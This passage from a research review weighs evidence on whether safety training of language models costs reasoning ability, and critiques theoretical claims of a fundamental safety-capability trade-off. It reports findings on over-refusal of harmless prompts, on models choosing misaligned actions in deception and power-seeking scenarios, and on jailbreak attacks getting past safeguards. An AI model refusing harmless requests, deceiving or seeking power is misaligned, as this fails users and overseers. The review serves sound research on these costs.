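The last row seems to show that a model can gain nearly all of the safety with no average loss of reasoning, but the row above it is a reason for caution. Low-rank training on the original data left all three safety scores unchanged, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman got strong safety from the same data. The settings were probably too weak to change the model, but if so, it is odd that rewriting the examples made such a difference.

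The reasoning tests also allowed only 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering. On one of them, s1.1-7B scored half as high as an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, perhaps because it ran out of tokens. If safety training shortened its reasoning, fewer of its answers would have been cut off, which could have hidden a real loss in reasoning ability.

Mou and colleagues trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, comparing full training with low-rank training. Full training lowered a Qwen model's MATH500 score from 71.2 to 60.4 percent, while low-rank training lowered it only to 70.2 percent. But low-rank training improved safety less: attacks from the WildJailbreak test succeeded 40 percent of the time before training, 7.8 percent after low-rank training, and 0.05 percent after full training. On a Mistral model, low-rank training left 7.2 percent of these attacks successful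 and lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a method that removes from each safety update the part that would harm general skills. Its headline result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it suggests. The result is an average gain across ten tests, with each change measured relative to the starting score, so a small change can count heavily when that score is low. The method beat ordinary training by 8.8 points, but about 7.5 of those come from SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge rather than reasoning. On that test, a Qwen model scored 0.5 percent after ordinary training and 3.0 percent with the new method.

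On GPQA, the same Qwen model scored 34.2 percent before safety training, 31.0 after ordinary safety training and 31.3 after the new method, so nearly all of the small loss remained. But the new method preserved the model's ability to follow instructions and made it about as safe as ordinary training did. Low-rank training lowered the GPQA score to 21.0 percent in this study, so its success elsewhere may depend on the settings.

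Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1 percent stories, articles and other documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. After further training in conversation and safety, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without them.

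Average capability fell from 49 to 45 percent when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47 percent when they were included only near the end. Adding them late caused no loss on school mathematics. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. They also measured choices in scenarios about deception and power-seeking, which can't be compared with refusals of harmful requests, and their models had no special training in reasoning.

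Guan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's deliberative alignment in 2024. As Mou and colleagues summarize it, the model reasons about a safety policy before it responds. A model trained this way may rely on its reasoning ability to behave safely, which is a reason to expect less conflict between safety training and reasoning. But we can't measure any remaining loss of reasoning ability, or tell whether the safety gain matches that of ordinary refusal training, without an otherwise identical model trained differently. The extra reasoning also makes responses slower, which is a separate drawback.

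### Size, data and current models

Xie and colleagues repeated their experiment on s1.1-32B, replacing one of the four reasoning tests. On the three tests used for both sizes, full training on the original DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. With rewritten data, the loss was about 9 points at both sizes. The larger model was therefore less vulnerable to unsuitable data, but its size did not reduce the loss that remained when full training used rewritten data.

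Even the size of the original loss is uncertain. Both studies trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate, and both made it almost perfectly safe. Afterward, the model scored 48.8 percent on MATH500 in Huang and colleagues' study and 74.4 percent in the later one. Some unreported difference in training or testing apparently affects the score as much as many of the remedies do.

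Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal safety examples from 100 to 600. Yet ten examples raised the average share of safe answers from 38 to 89 percent, which suggests that the model could already refuse and needed little training. However, models trained on so few examples also refused at least 48 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also contains harmless requests, reduced that to 19 percent.

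All of these remedies train reasoning models to imitate supplied answers. Leading developers also use reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting, and Huang and colleagues warned that their finding might not carry over to it. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for its main safety stage, with rewards that a program can check, and aims to preserve general ability.

Developers' reports give only indirect evidence. DeepSeek described the last stage of R1's training as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning, but Huang and colleagues cite a Cisco test in which automated attacks always got past R1's safeguards. OpenAI's comparison of refusals with safe completions used two safety-trained models, so it has no baseline without safety training. The small gap between Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on scientific tasks reflects safeguards added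 around a shared model, so it doesn't measure what that model may have lost in safety training.

Strong reasoning and relative safety can occur together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. But a ranking of different models can't show how much reasoning ability any of them lost to safety training.

### Verdict

There is perhaps a 95 percent chance that most of the reasoning loss in *Safety Tax* was incidental, because changing the form of the update or the wording of the examples recovered most of it while the models stayed nearly as safe. There is perhaps a 75 percent chance that a reasoning model of 7 to 32 billion parameters can become as safe as full training makes it while losing less than 2 points of average accuracy. The second estimate is lower because the best numerical result needs replication and the safety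 comparisons rarely included determined attackers.

We don't yet know whether safety training reduces reasoning ability in the largest current models. Evidence from smaller models suggests that any loss is small or avoidable, but none of those models were trained with the full mix of methods that developers use on the largest ones.

The most informative experiment would train two copies of a leading reasoning model from the same checkpoint, with the same reasoning tasks and computing budget. One copy would also train on safety tasks at every stage, including harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the other would get neutral tasks of the same length instead. The developer would repeat this at several model sizes, with several runs at each size, and check that the safety-trained copy withstands new attacks without refusing harmless requests.

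If the safe twin reasoned as well as the other, that would rule out a fundamental trade-off at that level of safety for that model. If it scored several points lower in every run, and neither larger models nor better training methods reduced the loss, the case for a fundamental trade-off would be much stronger.

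## Judging general claims that safety must cost capability

Experiments on reasoning models measure how one kind of safety training affects one kind of ability. Some researchers claim more broadly that safety always requires giving up some capability, and a few offer proofs. Others expect the right safety work to make systems more capable.

### Opposite claims, different baselines

The simplest argument that safety will always limit capability starts from trade-offs that developers face with any system. Staff and computers testing one model can't be building a stronger one at the same time. An AI agent that waits for a person to approve each plan works more slowly than one that doesn't. Access to money and the open internet lets an agent do more good and also more damage. An agent that keeps strictly to laws and customs will pass up some actions that would have turned out well. Better methods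 may reduce each of these trade-offs, but it is hard to see how any method could remove them all.

Some safety work helps capability, since testing also finds faults that make a system less useful. But once a developer has done the amount of testing that is best for capability, making the system safer means giving up some capability.

This argument is sound, but we can infer little from it about the size of the loss. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and its system scores 100 − 0.01 × (t − 20)² on capability when t of them do testing. The score peaks at 20 testers. It falls by a quarter of a point with 25 testers, by 4 points with 40 and by 25 points with 70. The first extra testers lower the score very little because the curve is flat at its peak.

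People who disagree use the term "negative alignment tax" for safety work that leaves a system more capable than before. Their main example is training on human feedback, which made language models less toxic and much better at following instructions, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. If more techniques like this exist, competition will spread them instead of discouraging them.

Critics reply that this training taught models both to answer questions, which made them more useful, and to refuse some questions, which made them safer but less useful to some people. A model trained only to answer might be more useful still. Similarly, an agent that plans before acting can check whether its plan will work and whether it is ethical. This agent may well perform better than one that acts immediately, but dropping the ethical check would save it a little time.

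Both sides can be right, because they use different baselines:

| Comparison | Can the cost be negative? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A safer system with its predecessor | Yes | Will developers want the new technique? |
| A system with its twin that had no safety training | Yes | Does this training reduce ability? |
| The best safe system with the best system of any kind | No | Is some cost unavoidable? |

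The last row compares the best safe system with the best system of any kind. The second group includes the first, so the tax can be zero but can't be negative. A technique can therefore have a negative tax by the first comparison and a positive one by the last.

The two sides also count different things as capability. People who argue for a permanent trade-off count speed, money and staff time, while the examples of a negative tax mostly concern how well a finished model performs. The claim that safety "always" or "never" reduces capability is too vague to test until someone specifies the baseline and the measure.

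### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers an exact definition. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, and the list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability have their own directions in this space, and that moving the point in a direction changes the corresponding quality. As some support for this, Young cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

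With one capability, two dimensions are enough. Draw the capability direction along the horizontal axis and the safety direction at an angle α to it. If training shifts the model's representations by x horizontally and y vertically, then

change in capability = x

change in safety = x cos α + y sin α.

Developers usually penalize training that changes a model's answers too much, which limits the total size of the shift. Call the limit B, so that x² + y² can be at most B². For any given x, the greatest safety comes from the largest y that the limit allows, which is √(B² − x²). The frontier is therefore

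change in safety = x cos α + √(B² − x²) sin α.

Some shift reaches every point on this curve, so under Young's assumptions it is the attainable frontier. These are its main features when B is 1:

| Angle between safety and capability | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
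| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The tax rate is the square of cos α, so it loses the sign. The rate is 0.25 both at 60 degrees, where the safest shift makes the model more capable, and at 120 degrees, where it makes the model less capable. By the formula, safety and capability rise together when the angle is near zero and conflict completely at 180 degrees, but Young describes an angle near zero as the hard case, in which any gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. Young does allow for a negative tax elsewhere, so the geometry can represent mutual benefit even though the tax rate can't. Reporting cos α instead would preserve the sign.

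The rate is still useful for calculating what share of the greatest safety gain a developer can get without changing capability at all. That share is the square root of (1 − rate), so even at a rate of 0.25, a developer can get 87 percent of the gain.

The limit B on change also creates a trade-off. At 90 degrees, a developer who uses the whole allowance on safety has none left for improving capability, like the company that moves its employees to testing. A developer who accepts a larger change can have more of both safety and capability.

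In this geometry, restricting the possible shifts can't create new combinations of gains in two safety aims, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Yet Young predicts that holding a capability fixed will improve the best combinations when that capability helps one aim and hurts the other. If the two aims are perpendicular and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability, the largest equal gain in both is 0.71 with or without the restriction. It appears to rise to 0.82 because Young divides each gain by its largest possible value, which the restriction lowers.

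### The part that shrinks with width

When there are many capabilities, the tax rate measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span. Young divides this overlap into two parts. One part is permanent because it comes from the tasks. For example, persuading people and manipulating them both require a good sense of what they believe. The other part is accidental. A model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features end up slightly aligned.

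The average size of the accidental part follows from Pythagoras's theorem. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and the d perpendicular axes add up to 1. The squared cosine between two random directions is therefore 1/d on average, and m unrelated capabilities together contribute about m/d:

tax rate ≈ permanent part + m/d.

If the permanent part is 0.09 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities, increasing the model's width from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the rate from about 0.19 to 0.10. The share of the safety gain available without losing capability rises from 90 to 95 percent. However wide the model becomes, the rate stays near or above 0.09. But if wider models also acquire more capabilities, the accidental part may not shrink. With 1,000 unrelated capabilities at a width of 10,000, the rate is again about 0.19.

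Young suggests that developers plot the tax on each task against model width. If the tax keeps falling, wider models will remove it, and if it levels off, the trade-off is fundamental. Young expects the tax to keep falling for arithmetic and translation, and to level off for chemistry and persuasive writing.

This is a sensible test, and it resembles the one in which researchers added training images to see whether the capability loss from robustness would vanish. It also has some of the same weaknesses. A tax that levels off may come from the training method, which can leave a model far short of its frontier. Young attributes the large reasoning losses in *Safety Tax* to an overlap between reasoning and safety directions. But rewriting the refusals in a model's own words avoided most of the loss, even though the starting model was the same and therefore had the same directions. A developer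 would need to use the best known training method at every width, or measure the directions directly.

The squared rate hides the cosine's sign here too. If the cosine for some task were −0.3 in a narrow model and +0.3 in a wide one, both points on the plot would be at 0.09. The tax would seem to have leveled off, even though a conflict had turned into a benefit.

Benchmark scores would not follow the formula either. If training moves a model straight along the safety direction, each capability changes in proportion to its cosine with that direction, not its square. For an unrelated capability, the cosine is typically about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Scores would therefore show small gains and losses that shrink by a factor of about three between those widths, while Young's rate shrinks by a factor of ten. Ordinary differences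 between training runs could easily hide these changes.

Finally, model families rarely differ only in width. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on a reasoning test and on TruthfulQA across 63 models that had received no safety training. In the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those with better reasoning scores tended to be less truthful (a correlation of −0.989). Among 34 leading models from ten laboratories, the correlation was +0.72. The size at which the relationship changed direction ranged from about 120 million to 7 billion parameters across families, and Amin attributes the differences to design and training data. Someone who plotted a tax against width across several families could mistake such differences for an effect of width.

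These correlations don't measure an alignment tax, because they compare different models and involve no safety training. A correlation near −1 is also less impressive than it looks when one score rises steadily with model size and the other falls. But the correlations do show why the sign matters, since squaring them gives 0.98 and 0.52, which makes a reversal look like a weakening relationship.

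Amin also found that dividing both scores by model width made the correlation positive in all five families tested, and took this as a sign that narrow models cause the conflict. Amin acknowledges that the division alone can produce this result. Suppose reasoning scores rise from 30 to 40 to 50 and truthfulness falls from 40 to 35 to 30, while the width doubles each time. Dividing by 1, 2 and 4 gives 30, 20 and 12.5 for reasoning and 40, 17.5 and 7.5 for truthfulness, so both now fall and the correlation becomes positive.

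### Whether safety has its own direction

Young's paper contains no experiments. It shows that several earlier results fit the theory, but Young says these results would also fit many similar theories and are not evidence for this one. The analysis covers average behavior and small changes to a model, so it doesn't apply to attacks designed to find the worst case.

The assumption that safety is a direction is also uncertain. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the weight changes that had turned each base model into an aligned one and identified the directions in which those changes were largest. They then trained the aligned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions.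 This preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the harmfulness than keeping the part along random directions did.

In a second test, a fifth of the new training examples were harmful. Removing the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the same directions made the models both less harmful and worse at mathematics. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activated overlapping regions inside the models.

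These results don't refute Young's theory, which allows for overlap, but they make it less likely that a developer could find one clean safety direction and calculate the tax from it in advance. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defenses based on such directions face fundamental limits. That goes further than their evidence, which covers only a few ways of choosing directions in models with at most 7 billion parameters. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* did better by protecting the directions that matter for general skills instead.

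### An upper limit is not a minimum cost

To prove that a trade-off is fundamental, one has to show that the loss can't fall below some level. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead proves limits that the loss can't exceed. The loss could be zero and still satisfy those limits, so the theorems don't show that any loss is unavoidable.

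The main theorem covers a developer who trains an aligned model on a new task while also training it on safety data. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the safety data. If the training finds the best possible solution, then

capability loss ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x).

The sum runs over the inputs that appear in both datasets. D(x) is the share of the safety data with input x, and KL(x) is the divergence between the two datasets' answers to x. For example, the capability loss is at most 0.1 if λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety inputs also appear in the task data, and the divergence on each is 2. If the datasets share no inputs, the loss is zero.

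A companion theorem sets an upper limit on the loss of safety. For a developer who has the original safety data, that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. So when the datasets share no inputs, the developer can bring the safety loss close to zero by making λ very large, still without losing capability. Despite the paper's title, the two theorems together describe conditions under which the trade-off disappears.

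The theorems assume that one model can represent the right answers to both sets of inputs, and testing that assumption would require joint training. A real conflict also remains if the safety data pair a question with a refusal and the task data pair it with an answer. But this conflict comes from the labels, so a developer can often remove it by changing them.

Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, as the safety data for a Llama model. They measured lost safety by how much worse the model became at predicting those answers and didn't test it on harmful requests, so the experiments are not really about safety. Training on code, which overlaps little with Orca, caused the smallest capability loss, as the theorem suggests. Another method, which kept the weights close to their starting values, limited capability more. Since the loss depended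 on the data and the method, the experiments are poor evidence that the loss is unavoidable.

Newer measurements contradict Chen and colleagues' starting observation that training for capability "inevitably compromises safety". In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety usually got worse early in training but then recovered. By the end, both models with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers about as often as before training, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average.

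Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that can create a false link between safety and capability. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered unsafe requests with a single letter. The program that judged safety marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so it counted the models' lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

A paper with the opposite title has a similar logical weakness. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They treat the model as choosing among lines of reasoning, and show that the best training result multiplies each line's probability by a factor that grows with its chance of success. If successful and unsuccessful lines are equally safe, shifting probability toward the successful ones leaves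 safety unchanged.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on that condition. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning succeed and 90 percent of all its lines are safe. If 90 percent of the successful lines and 90 percent of the others are safe, training leaves the overall share unchanged. If 80 percent of the successful lines and 100 percent of the others are safe, training lowers the overall share toward 80 percent. Experiments can test whether success and safety are independent. Cho and colleagues report that Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters improved at reasoning and stayed as safe or became safer on five sets of unsafe requests. This is evidence against a general law, though it covers only mathematics and programming.

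### Rare is not the same as impossible to find

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. Part of the argument is a count of possible policies, which are rules that turn inputs into actions. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 possible policies with a yes-or-no output, and with ten there are about 10³⁰⁸. If only one of them is safe, it is a tiny share of the total, and Yao concludes that training will not find it.

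The same reasoning would rule out accurate policies. If someone labeled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random, the chance of getting at least 90 percent right would be less than one in 10⁷⁶⁰⁰. Yet developers routinely train networks that do better than that, because training repeatedly changes a network in whatever direction reduces its errors, rather than picking one at random. A programmer can also write a safe policy directly. Yao's own example, which always outputs zero, takes one line of code.

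In a second, geometric version of the argument, Yao claims that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, and that a training path will therefore miss them. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting is a counterexample to the second step. Only one pair of weights, 2 and 0, solves both of its tasks, and a single point in a plane has no area, but alternating between the tasks still brings the weights arbitrarily close to that point. Yao's proof excludes such cases by assuming as an axiom that training paths don't meet sets of zero volume, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

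The claim that safe networks have zero volume in weight space is also unproven. Yao counts a network as safe if its inputs stay at least a required distance from any decision boundary, and argues that a small change in weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But Yao also notes that the inputs' distance from the boundary changes continuously with the weights. If a network's inputs are twice the required distance from any boundary, all networks with sufficiently similar weights are also safe, and together they have positive volume.

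Yao extends the result to policies that may fail occasionally, but the proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose limit on failures also meets a stricter one, when only the reverse is true. Yao's own experiment contradicts the extended result. Of 50,000 random simple policies, 0.372 percent had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm, so picking such policies at random would turn up a safe one after about 270 tries on average.

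Yao's argument about verification is stronger. No known method can efficiently check, in the worst case, that an arbitrary policy is safe on every input. That limits what developers can prove about systems they didn't design to be checkable, but a system can be safe without a proof. Looser guarantees for ordinary use are also easy to get. If a system passes 300 random tests without a failure, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion this way takes about 3 billion tests, and random tests are weak evidence of how a system will handle deliberate attacks.

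The lack of examples is a more serious difficulty. Training can find rare accurate policies because labeled examples show which changes help. A disaster that occurs once in a million cases will rarely appear in the training data, so training may not steer the model away from it. Developers can create examples, as in adversarial training, but only for dangers they think to look for.

None of these arguments describes a trade-off, since they would apply to a useless system almost as much as to a capable one. Yao's one direct claim about the trade-off is that in highly capable models, changes that increase capability generally reduce safety. In Young's terms, the angle would be greater than 90 degrees. Yao's reason is that capability depends on broad patterns and safety on sharp exceptions, but the paper neither derives nor measures this. The Qwen model that became safer while learning its tasks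 shows that the two can improve together in a small model. Researchers would have to measure the angle for the most capable models.
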